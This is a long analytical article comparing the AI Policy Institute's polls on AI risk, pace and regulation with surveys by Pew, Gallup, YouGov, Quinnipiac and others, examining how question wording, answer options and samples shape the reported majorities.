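# AI Policy Institute polls compared with independent surveys of attitudes to AI risk

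## AIPI, the independent pollsters and the dispute over AIPI's numbers

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US think tank that polls American voters about artificial intelligence and advocates regulating it. Daniel Colson, who had co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, started it in 2023. AIPI has since polled on catastrophic risk, safety testing, chip exports, data centres and individual bills, and it usually reports large majorities in favour of caution. Pew Research Center, Gallup and several universities also poll Americans about AI. Their results often lean the same way as AIPI's, but the percentages can differ a good deal. AIPI takes its figures to Congress, so it matters whether they reflect voters' views or the way AIPI asks its questions.

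### An advocate that polls

AIPI was open about its purpose from the start. In its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it wrote that the AI field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill the role. It also meant to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to use polling to establish itself in Washington as an expert on AI safety. That December, Colson argued in the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *What the public really thinks about AI* (2023) that the public's fears should spur regulators to act.

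AIPI now describes itself differently. It says it "conducts independent research and polling" both in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on a June 2026 survey, and on its homepage, *Understanding AI's Trajectory to Inform the National Conversation*. Neither text mentions shaping opinion. AIPI's fundraising language is closer to that of 2023. In a 2026 appeal on the charity-funding site Manifund, it told donors that it helps "align political incentives" by raising voters' awareness through the media and showing elected officials what voters prefer. It gave its base budget for 2026 as $3.87 million, about a quarter of it for polling, research and events, and listed recent grants of $1.435 million and $200,000 from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund. By "independent" AIPI seems to mean independent of the AI industry, since the same appeal sets its work against "industry-funded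 narratives", and it plainly doesn't mean neutral on regulation.

The polling firm YouGov fielded AIPI's first survey, of 1,001 voters, from July 18 to 21, 2023. It found that 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, while 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited. Seven in ten agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The news site Axios, which had the results first, also reported in *Exclusive poll* that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. AIPI's launch release gives two different figures for the share who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% in the opening and 86% in the list of findings. AIPI's homepage now gives 82% for slowing down, still next to 8% for speeding up. This seems more likely to be a copying error than the result of a new survey, because 82% was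 also the share who distrusted technology executives.

AIPI now writes and administers its own questionnaire. For the June 2026 survey, it reached 1,007 likely voters in two days through Cint Exchange, a supplier of online respondents. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. AIPI staff reviewed the questions for "balanced framing", and AIPI publishes the wording of every question, which allows outsiders to check that claim.

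### The comparison surveys

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the spread of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The Associated Press and the research institute NORC jointly run the AP-NORC Center (2026), which conducts polls. Two commercial firms poll regularly for news organisations, Ipsos (2026) for Reuters and YouGov for The Economist (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2025) published a national poll on AI in April 2025. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland presents respondents with policy arguments before asking for their views, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania interviews largely the same people in each wave. Gallup and Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit close to the effective altruism movement, have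 also polled on AI.

| Pollster | Sponsor | Whom it samples | How it finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | Its donors | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Opt-in panels, through Cint |
| Pew Research Center | Mainly The Pew Charitable Trusts | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Probability panel |
| Gallup | Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025 AI survey) | Adults | Probability panel |
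| AP-NORC Center | Associated Press and NORC | 3,040 adults, June 2026 | Probability panel |
| Ipsos | Reuters | 1,262 adults, June 2026 | Probability panel |
| The Economist/YouGov | The Economist | 1,679 adult citizens, June 2026 | Opt-in panel |
| Quinnipiac University | The university | Adults | Random telephone dialling |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The centre | 1,320 adults, June–July 2026 | Probability panel |
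| Program for Public Consultation | The university programme | 1,202 adults, 2025 | Opt-in panels, including Cint |
| Rethink Priorities | Its donors | Adults | Opt-in online respondents |

The June 2026 polls from AP-NORC, Ipsos and YouGov covered politics in general. The table includes them only to show whom each organisation normally surveys.

The other pollsters are independent to varying degrees. AIPI paid YouGov to field its first poll, though YouGov also serves as a check on AIPI. Gallup conducted its 2025 AI survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in AI. The Maryland academics recruited respondents through the same marketplace AIPI uses. A respected firm's involvement in a poll is mostly evidence of the sample's quality, since the client may have written the questions.

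### How samples and questions move a number

Pollsters publish toplines, which list each question with the share of all respondents who gave each answer. For example, in AIPI's June 2026 topline, *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% agreed with a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, so the chance that a given American would be in it is unknown. A probability panel starts from random selection, usually of postal addresses. The two do differ, but less than their names suggest. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 86% of the panellists Pew approached in June 2026 answered, but the response rate falls to 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join or dropped out. Random selection gives Pew a known starting point from which to correct for that loss, which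 opt-in pollsters lack. Some online polls also attract what Pew calls bogus respondents, people who don't answer in good faith, a problem that AIPI's attention checks partly address.

AIPI's sampling is ordinary for the field. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on a database of mostly academic surveys from 2014 to 2023. Only 18% of the surveys used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

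AIPI polls likely voters, who are older on average than adults in general, so it should find somewhat more concern about AI than a poll of all adults would, even with identical questions. In its June survey, concern rose from 41% among those aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and over.

The form of the question can also affect the result. A forced choice makes respondents pick between two stated positions. AIPI asked whether government review of advanced models should be required or voluntary, and 65% chose required, 22% chose voluntary and the rest were not sure. Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, was 43 points. An agree/disagree item, such as the off-switch question, presents one statement and no alternative. Some people agree with almost any statement put to them, a habit known as acquiescence, and they would presumably also have agreed that companies should decide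 for themselves whether to build an off switch. They probably account for some of the 86% who agreed, but nobody can tell how much without also asking the reverse question.

Poll summaries can mislead when they leave out people who chose a middle option. Dreksler and colleagues illustrate this with a British government survey in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% called the two equal. The first two figures alone show pessimists outnumbering optimists two to one but omit the largest group. Pew's main AI question offers "equally concerned and excited" as its middle option, while AIPI offers "totally neutral", which does not mean quite the same thing.

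### The case for AIPI's numbers and the case against

AIPI's defenders first argue that similar results recur across question wordings and pollsters. In June 2026 AIPI asked voters about federal oversight of AI in eight different framings, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, always far ahead of the alternative. Democrats and Republicans differed by two points on a formal review before release. Organisations with different aims also find majorities for limiting or regulating AI. America's New Majority Project, a polling effort linked to the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, warned in 2024 that limits on AI might hand the lead to China, but still found that 66% of Americans favoured policies that limit rapid development, with hardly any gap between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies reports in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that it tried to word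 every question neutrally. It found majorities for regulation, and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry.

The Maryland work is the best evidence on this side, because the researchers also presented respondents with strong arguments against regulation. CISSM, the university's centre for international security studies, reported that majorities of 59% to 69% found those arguments convincing, but 79% still ended up favouring a government test for AI programs that make decisions about people. AIPI's defenders say that if it had manufactured its majority, other surveys would not keep finding one. This is a good argument about the direction of opinion, but a weaker one about the size of the majority, since a pollster can add ten points to a majority that already exists.

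Sceptics first point out that AIPI wrote all eight of those framings, so their agreement can't expose a slant they share. In one forced choice, the option for more safety review mentions cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. The rival option mentions helping American companies develop AI quickly, but no cure or useful product that speed might bring. Respondents favoured more safety review by 69% to 19%. In an agree/disagree item, 84% agreed that there "is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it, but respondents who doubted the first half and liked the second had no way to say so. AIPI answers that its questions name costs, including slower innovation, as well as risks, and that most of its policy items pair each option with its strongest objection. Several do, but readers have to judge question by question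 whether the objections carry equal weight.

Named critics have mostly targeted pollsters other than AIPI. In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticised a Blue Rose Research survey for "false and tendentious dichotomies", emotionally loaded language and a selective choice of headlines. It objected that Blue Rose was testing messages for Democrats. AIPI does not do that, though it also relies on forced choices. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, objected in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* to organisations that use surveys to find messages that will turn people against AI, and gave a British group as his example. Criticism of AIPI itself is harder to attribute to named critics. Garrison Lovely, writing in The American Prospect, called it a "pro-regulation polling shop" but quoted a Democratic strategist who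 thought its question on SB 1047 was much fairer than one from the California Chamber of Commerce. SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. AIPI acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" on the bill in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, and wrote that poll with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation.

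Every pollster in the table also faces the problem that many respondents may have had no view until someone asked. In 2023 AIPI described Effective Accelerationists to voters as a group that wants to do everything possible to speed up AI, and reported in *New Poll* that 65% viewed them unfavourably and 13% favourably. Few of those voters are likely to have heard of the group before, so the result is largely a reaction to the description. Dreksler and colleagues note that many surveys assume familiarity with AI without measuring it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. More people answered "about the same" on AI regulation (24%) than on any other area, and the centre suggested that the issue may be too new to have party lines.

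Partisan gaps can appear quickly. Later in 2026 AIPI asked about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that President Trump and six AI companies had signed. AIPI's *Media* page lists support from 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats. That is a gap of 28 points, compared with gaps of two to six points on its main safety questions in June. A voluntary pledge differs from a mandatory review, so this isn't a clean test, but the wider gap is what one would expect if many people were taking their cue from Trump's name.

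Pew's long-running question provides evidence against this. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in late 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three surveys since. Individuals could be changing their minds while the average holds steady, but three years of nearly identical results make it hard to dismiss the general worry as something respondents invent on the spot. Views on a particular agency or licensing rule are probably much less firm.

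The dispute is mainly about how far AIPI's percentages overstate what Americans want done about AI, and less about whether Americans are uneasy. Three tests are relevant. First, if AIPI has found a real majority, other pollsters who ask nearly the same question should get nearly the same answer. Second, where the answers differ, the gaps should follow differences in wording, such as a missing middle option or a named catastrophe, regardless of who sponsored the poll. Third, AIPI's samples and reporting must be sound, because even a fair question produces a bad number if the sample is unrepresentative or the press release misstates the result.

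## Concern, pace and safety rules: where the surveys agree

Other pollsters have asked close equivalents of three AIPI questions: whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, whether it is moving too fast, and whether safety rules should come before speed. If AIPI's question design produced its majorities, its results should be more lopsided than other pollsters' on all three. Its results on concern and safety rules are, if anything, less lopsided. Its early figures on pace were well above those of other pollsters, and the answer options it offered explain much of the difference.

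### Concerned or excited

AIPI and Pew asked about concern over AI within about two weeks of each other in both 2023 and 2026. In June 2026 AIPI asked voters whether they were "more excited about growth in artificial intelligence or more concerned about the risks". Pew asks how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that Pew shuffles the two one-sided answers and always puts the middle option last. Pew's latest figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

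| Poll | Dates | Population | Concerned | Middle option | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | July 18–21, 2023 | 1,001 voters | 62% | 16% "totally neutral" | 21% |
| Pew Research Center | July 31–August 6, 2023 | 11,201 adults | 52% | 36% "equally" | 10% |
| AIPI | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 56% | 19% "totally neutral" (another 6% not sure) | 18% |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 adults | 52% | 37% "equally" | 9% |

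AIPI has a larger share of concerned people than Pew in both years, but also about twice Pew's share of excited people, because fewer of its respondents chose the middle option. In June 2026, 56% of AIPI's respondents were concerned and 18% were excited, so 76% of those who took a side were concerned. Pew's figures were 52% and 9%, which makes 85%. In 2023, the concerned share of those who took a side was 75% for AIPI and 84% for Pew.

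This doesn't make AIPI's question milder than Pew's. AIPI lets people say they are "mostly" or "somewhat" concerned or excited, so someone with a slight leaning has an answer to pick. In June 2026, 22% of voters were somewhat concerned and 13% somewhat excited, while 34% were mostly concerned and 5% mostly excited. Among those who felt "mostly" one way, 87% were concerned, close to Pew's 85%. Many of AIPI's "somewhat excited" voters would probably have told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited.

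Several features of the 2026 question should have pushed AIPI's result towards concern. It contrasts "growth" with "risks" and comes 24th in the topline, after items that mention bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. AIPI's older sample of likely voters should have had the same effect. In January 2025, AIPI put the question first in its poll and ended it with "or more concerned?", without mentioning risks (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). The result was 50% concerned, 25% excited and 25% neutral, so 67% of those who took a side were concerned. Part of the later rise may therefore come from the new wording and position, though AIPI's sample changed too. But these features can't have created AIPI's 2026 majority, because it was no more one-sided than Pew's.

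AIPI's series is a poor guide to trends, however. The share concerned was 62% in July 2023, 58% in *AIPI Survey*, a topline dated May 3 and apparently from 2024, then 50% and 56%. Pew's share hardly moved over the same period. Pew's much larger samples and fixed wording make it more likely that concern held roughly steady than that it fell by 12 points in 18 months and then partly recovered, as AIPI's figures imply.

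### Too fast, or about right

The best-known result on pace, the 72% to 8% for slowing down in AIPI's launch release, seems to combine answers to two different questions. The research group AI Impacts lists the two results separately in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024). After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. On the other question, 72% wanted to slow down development and deployment and 12% wanted to speed both up.

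The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* reported 82% to 8% when the poll came out, and Humanist Perspectives' *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023) quotes the same figures from AIPI. The 82% on AIPI's homepage is therefore a genuine result, although it looks like a copying error when compared with the release. The figures that don't belong together are probably the 72% and 8%.

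The 72% to 12% result is the better one to compare with other polls, since AI Impacts mentions no arguments before that question. It also lists no middle option such as "about the right pace", and the remaining 16% were presumably unsure. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to artificial minds, offered a middle option in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In that survey, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain.

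If AIMS had not offered the "fine" answer, and about three quarters of the people who chose it had picked "too fast" and the rest "too slow", its result would have been roughly 72% to 10%, almost exactly the same as AIPI's. That split seems plausible, because someone content with the present speed may well find "slower" a safer answer than "faster".

The same explanation doesn't fully account for every poll from that year. In March 2023 the research firm Public First asked what should happen to AI development, and 33% said it should slow down, 39% said it should continue at about the same pace and 11% said it should accelerate. The result would match AIPI's 72% only if everyone who preferred the same pace had chosen slowing down instead, so some other difference must have contributed. Opinion was moving quickly at the time, as the jump in Pew's concern figure shows.

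AIPI's May 3 poll shows even more clearly how leaving out an answer option can affect results. Asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, 83% of respondents said slower and 17% said faster. Those figures add up to 100%, so the question had no middle option or "not sure". Yet only 50% of the same respondents agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 33% disagreed. About a third of the sample, then, preferred "slower" to "faster" without endorsing a significant slowdown.

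By 2026, majorities were choosing "too fast" even when a middle option was available. Pew's figures appear in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). YouGov asked about the pace of development for The Economist in early May (YouGov, 2026) and asked a similar question three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI in the United States.

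| Poll | Date | Population | Too fast, or slow down | About right, or same pace | Too slow, or speed up | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | March 2023 | 2,052 online respondents | 33% | 39% | 11% | 17% |
| AIPI | July 2023 | 1,001 voters | 72% | None listed | 12% | 16% |
| AIMS | 2023 | Adults | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| AIPI | May 3, apparently 2024 | 1,053 online respondents | 83% | Not offered | 17% | Not offered |
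| Fox News | January 2026 | Registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Few |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 9–11, 2026 | Adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | None shown |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1, 2026 | Adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | About 12% |

In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) offered respondents four courses of action in September. Of these respondents, 47% chose slowing down, and another 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

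The later YouGov result is six points lower than the one from three weeks before because more people gave no view. Excluding them raises the later figure from 65% to 74%, slightly above the earlier 71%. The same calculation raises Pew's 63% to 75%. The Fox News figure is lower, at a little over 60%, perhaps because the poll asked about the use of AI rather than its development.

It is harder to tell whether opinion has moved since 2023. AIMS and Pew offered nearly the same set of answers, and among people with a view, the share saying "too fast" rose from 60% in AIMS to 75% in Pew's 2026 survey. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 63% of voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. But Pew's concern figure has stayed level since 2023. In AIPI's own polls, agreement with stopping or significantly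 slowing AI fell for a time, from 62% in July 2023 to 50% in the May 3 poll, though AIPI had stopped using YouGov in between.

Some of the increase on pace is probably real. People can become more likely to say AI is moving too fast without becoming more concerned than excited about it, especially if they were already concerned. But the comparison uses polls from two different pollsters, so the size of the shift is uncertain. AIPI did not ask about pace in its June 2026 survey. Its 72% from 2023 is close to what other pollsters find now, but it was too high as an estimate of how many voters in 2023 would have chosen slowing down if "same pace" had also been an option.

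### Safety rules against speed

AIPI asked voters to choose between caution and speed in June 2024, and TIME published the results. Gallup asked adults a similar question in 2025 (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News and Quinnipiac have since asked their own versions.

| Poll | Date and population | Answer for caution | Answer for speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
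| AIPI | June 2024, 1,040 Americans | "taking a careful controlled approach" | "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be first | Caution: 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans |
| Gallup | 2025, adults | "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if development is slower | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News | December 12–15, 2025, 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
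| AIPI | June 10–11, 2026, 1,007 likely voters | "Focus more on AI safety review" | "Focus more on AI opportunity" | 69% to 19% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, adults | Support "independent safety standards", "even if it slows down AI development" | Oppose them | 86% to 9% |

Among those who took a side, 78% chose caution in AIPI's 2026 poll, compared with about 80% in Fox's, 90% in Gallup's and 91% in Quinnipiac's. AIPI's result is again the least lopsided, even though its cautious option named catastrophes. In an April 2023 Ipsos poll, 75% called "unchecked development of AI" the bigger risk and 21% chose government regulation that slows development, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023).

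The independent questions are slanted too. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which implies that rules exist and that the alternative is to remove them. In 2024, as TIME noted, the United States had no comprehensive AI regulation. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, and did not ask which rules people had in mind. Data security is probably easy to favour, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone who cares about privacy but has never thought about AI catastrophes would still have been counted in Gallup's 80%.

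Quinnipiac asked about one proposal without offering an alternative, and it polled after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. AIPI's closest equivalent is a June 2026 question about a bill to require safety tests before release. AIPI told voters that opponents feared slower innovation and too much government control, and 71% supported the bill, 13% opposed it and 16% were not sure. Quinnipiac's 86% support is higher partly because fewer people were undecided, but its question also mentioned only one drawback, compared with two in AIPI's.

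Support for caution is lower when a question mentions a benefit of speed. In AIPI's June 2024 poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. In January 2025, AIPI offered two ways of keeping America's lead. 45% chose export controls and security requirements to hold China back, 25% chose subsidies and lighter regulation to speed America up, and 30% were not sure. These questions are as much about rivalry with China as about safety, so they don't contradict the larger majorities, but they show that AIPI's own results for the cautious side range from 45% to 75%. Fox's question is the main evidence that caution can keep a large majority when China is mentioned, since 8 in 10 voters preferred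 care even when staying ahead of China was the stated reason for speed.

None of these polls asked people to give up anything of their own. The usual downside in the question is slower AI development, but 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and they would see "even if it slows down AI development" as a second benefit. A harder question would attach a loss they cared about, such as higher prices, a delayed medical treatment or a Chinese lead. Gallup asked about safety rules and the American lead in the same survey, but didn't ask people to choose between them. It found that 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people must want both the rules and the lead. Vigers and Lall take the 80% as a sign that Americans would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. The answers support that on speed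 alone, but they don't show which aim people would drop if rules put the lead at risk.

The polls are also weak evidence of how people will vote. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A week later, AIPI found 69% in favour of more safety review. In AIPI's polling, 74% said AI would become a more important political issue, but that is a prediction about politics in general, not about what will decide their own vote.

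## Extinction, bans and who should regulate: where the answers depend on the question

The questions about concern, pace and safety rules were similar enough to compare almost directly. Pollsters' questions about extinction, bans and regulators varied far more, and so did the results. In spring and summer 2023 alone, the share of Americans who seemed to take extinction from AI seriously ranged from 4% to 76%. Wording explains most of these gaps. AIPI got its highest numbers on the questions that were easiest to say yes to, though it also asked some harder ones.

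### Whether extinction is possible, worrying or likely

In July 2023, 76% of voters told AIPI that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. More than 80% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. These questions are about possibility, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully say that it could happen, especially since "eventually" sets no time limit.

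Three months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 adults how likely extinction from AI was. It was following up a YouGov poll, again with no time limit, in which 17% called it very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities did set time limits, and 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. It also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last among the named threats with 4%, behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

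| What the question measured | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | AIPI, July 2023 | 76% |
| Concern that AI might end the human race | YouGov, spring 2023 | 46% (18% very concerned) |
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% (38% very concerned) |
| Daily worry about AI's negative effects of any kind | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 28% worry at least a fair amount |
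| Probability of extinction, no time limit | YouGov, spring 2023 | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Probability of extinction, no time limit reported | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Probability within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Probability within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rank: AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

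YouGov also fielded AIPI's survey, so the sample probably explains little of the gap between 76% and 44%. The main difference is that AIPI asked what could happen and YouGov asked what was likely. The further drop to 22% and 9% comes partly from the time limits. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which may have attracted people who would have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll.

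The 4% figure shows that AI was rarely people's first answer in 2023, but it is almost no evidence of how likely they thought AI was to end humanity. A person who gave nuclear war a 30% chance of ending humanity and AI a 20% chance would be very worried about AI, but would still pick nuclear war.

Some respondents might also have hidden their fears to avoid sounding unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. The gap could mean that respondents slightly under-reported their fears, or that they overestimated how worried others are. Even the average guess is far below AIPI's 76%.

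Questions about concern are harder to interpret. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" people might think extinction is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. When it asked about worry in daily life, 72% worried only a little or not at all, even though the question covered every kind of harm from AI. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned in September 2026, but its question mixed concern with possibility by asking whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Threatening survival is also a weaker outcome than ending the human race, which YouGov asked about in 2023.

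A change of opinion therefore can't explain all of the rise from 46% to 73%, though it probably explains some of it, since Quinnipiac polled after public warnings about rogue AI agents. The share of people who think extinction is likely shows no matching rise. Jain reports 27% in 2026, well below YouGov's 44% three years earlier, although different pollsters asked the two questions.

Jain's figures also help interpret AIPI's finding that 70% wanted reducing extinction risk to be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. That wording lets people add a priority without giving one up. In The Argument's poll, voters could name only two top issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so and left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI. Most of the 6% who named AI must have done so for other reasons.

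When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Most Americans still worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The distinction matters for AIPI's policy questions because its "regulatory guardrails" option combines preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons with preventing it from evading human control. Respondents who cared only about bioweapons would choose it too, so its popularity can't show how many voters want protection from runaway AI in particular.

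### How the alternative changes support for a ban

In June 2026 AIPI tested three policies against each other in pairs: a ban, guardrails and no regulation. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until research had shown that they would be safe. The guardrails would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. With no regulation, users would be solely responsible for illegal activity and producers would face no new rules.

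| Pairing | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |

The 63% who chose a ban over the unregulated alternative and the 21% who chose one over guardrails are more informative together than separately, though either side of the debate could accurately quote the figure that suits it. Anyone who prefers guardrails to a ban would not pick the ban from a list of all three policies, so the ban could win at most 21%, plus some of the 13% who were unsure. AIPI interprets its result similarly, describing the 63% as a rejection of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition. This is some of the better evidence of AIPI's good faith, because it could have presented the 63% as a large majority for a ban and chose not to.

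The results by party also depend on the alternative offered. When the alternative to a ban was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. When the alternative was guardrails, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans did. So much of the Democratic support for a ban seems to have been support for some kind of action rather than for a ban in particular.

Other pollsters find a similar pattern when they offer an option between stopping and continuing. Quinnipiac's question on pace had four options, and more people chose slowing down (47%) than stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety (30%). CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's 30% is higher than AIPI's 21%, but Quinnipiac's condition is easier to meet because it requires evaluating a system's safety rather than proving it. Quinnipiac also asked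 what companies should do and didn't propose making anything illegal.

Majorities support a halt when questions offer no such compromise. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety, close to AIPI's 63%. But nearly three-quarters in the same survey supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of adults must have backed both policies, although development can't be both paused and slow. They probably wanted much more caution and accepted whichever cautious policy they were asked about.

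Adding an objection to a question seems to affect support less than adding another policy. In spring 2023 YouGov tested three descriptions of a proposed pause on some AI research and found 58% to 61% support. The version with a short opposing statement got 60%. Rethink Priorities mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed, left out how many people had signed the open letter for a pause, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. It attributes the lower support to its more neutral framing, but part of the difference may instead come from the 20% who chose its neutral answer, since YouGov's opposing statement had hardly any effect.

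AIPI's questions about data centres show the effect of changing the alternative more clearly, because the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose to keep data centres out of their community and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative included AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. In a direct comparison, 73% preferred regulated data centres and 6% preferred unregulated ones.

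AIPI concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules. That may overstate how much its guardrails matter to voters. They cover safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not electricity bills, water or noise, which are common local objections. Some people may have switched because the regulated option looked like a reasonable compromise and came with job protections.

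The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from June and July that used a plainer question, with no mention of AI rules. In that survey, 61% opposed new data centres in their area, 14% were in favour and 25% were neither. The 61% is much closer to AIPI's 57% than to its 38%, which suggests that people who hear nothing about guardrails don't assume them. However, opposing a data centre is milder than wanting to ban one, and only 44% in the Annenberg survey were strongly opposed, so AIPI's 38% may be a fair estimate of how many would refuse a data centre on almost any terms.

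Opinion on data centres is also moving fast. Opposition was 49% in Annenberg's February–March survey. The increase between the two surveys did not come from a different sample, because mostly the same people answered both. Opinion can therefore shift enough in a few months to explain a gap of a few points between two data-centre polls, even if their wording has no effect.

### Who should write the rules and who should check them

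When AIPI's June survey offered a choice between safety standards led by the government and standards led by companies, 62% chose the government, 24% chose companies and 14% were not sure. Gallup's 2025 survey seems to contradict this. Vigers and Lall report that 54% thought the government should create rules for AI companies, and 53% thought companies should create a shared set of rules.

Gallup let people choose more than one answer, and the shares for its three answers on who should make the rules add up to 123%. Many Americans evidently see no conflict between government rules and industry rules. AIPI asked people to choose between the two, and most of those who took a side chose the government. Both results can be right, but AIPI's is a poor measure of how many people object to companies having a role.

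The company options also differed. Only 16% in Gallup's survey wanted each company to write its own rules. AIPI's company-led option was closer to this than to Gallup's popular answer, because firms would follow "their own safety standards" and judge for themselves whether they met them. An option with common industry standards checked by outsiders would almost certainly have done better than 24%.

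AIPI's two options also left out independent experts. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves. Technology companies also ranked below international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations when the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide on the development of very advanced AI. Some of AIPI's 62% may therefore have chosen the government because it was the only outside body offered.

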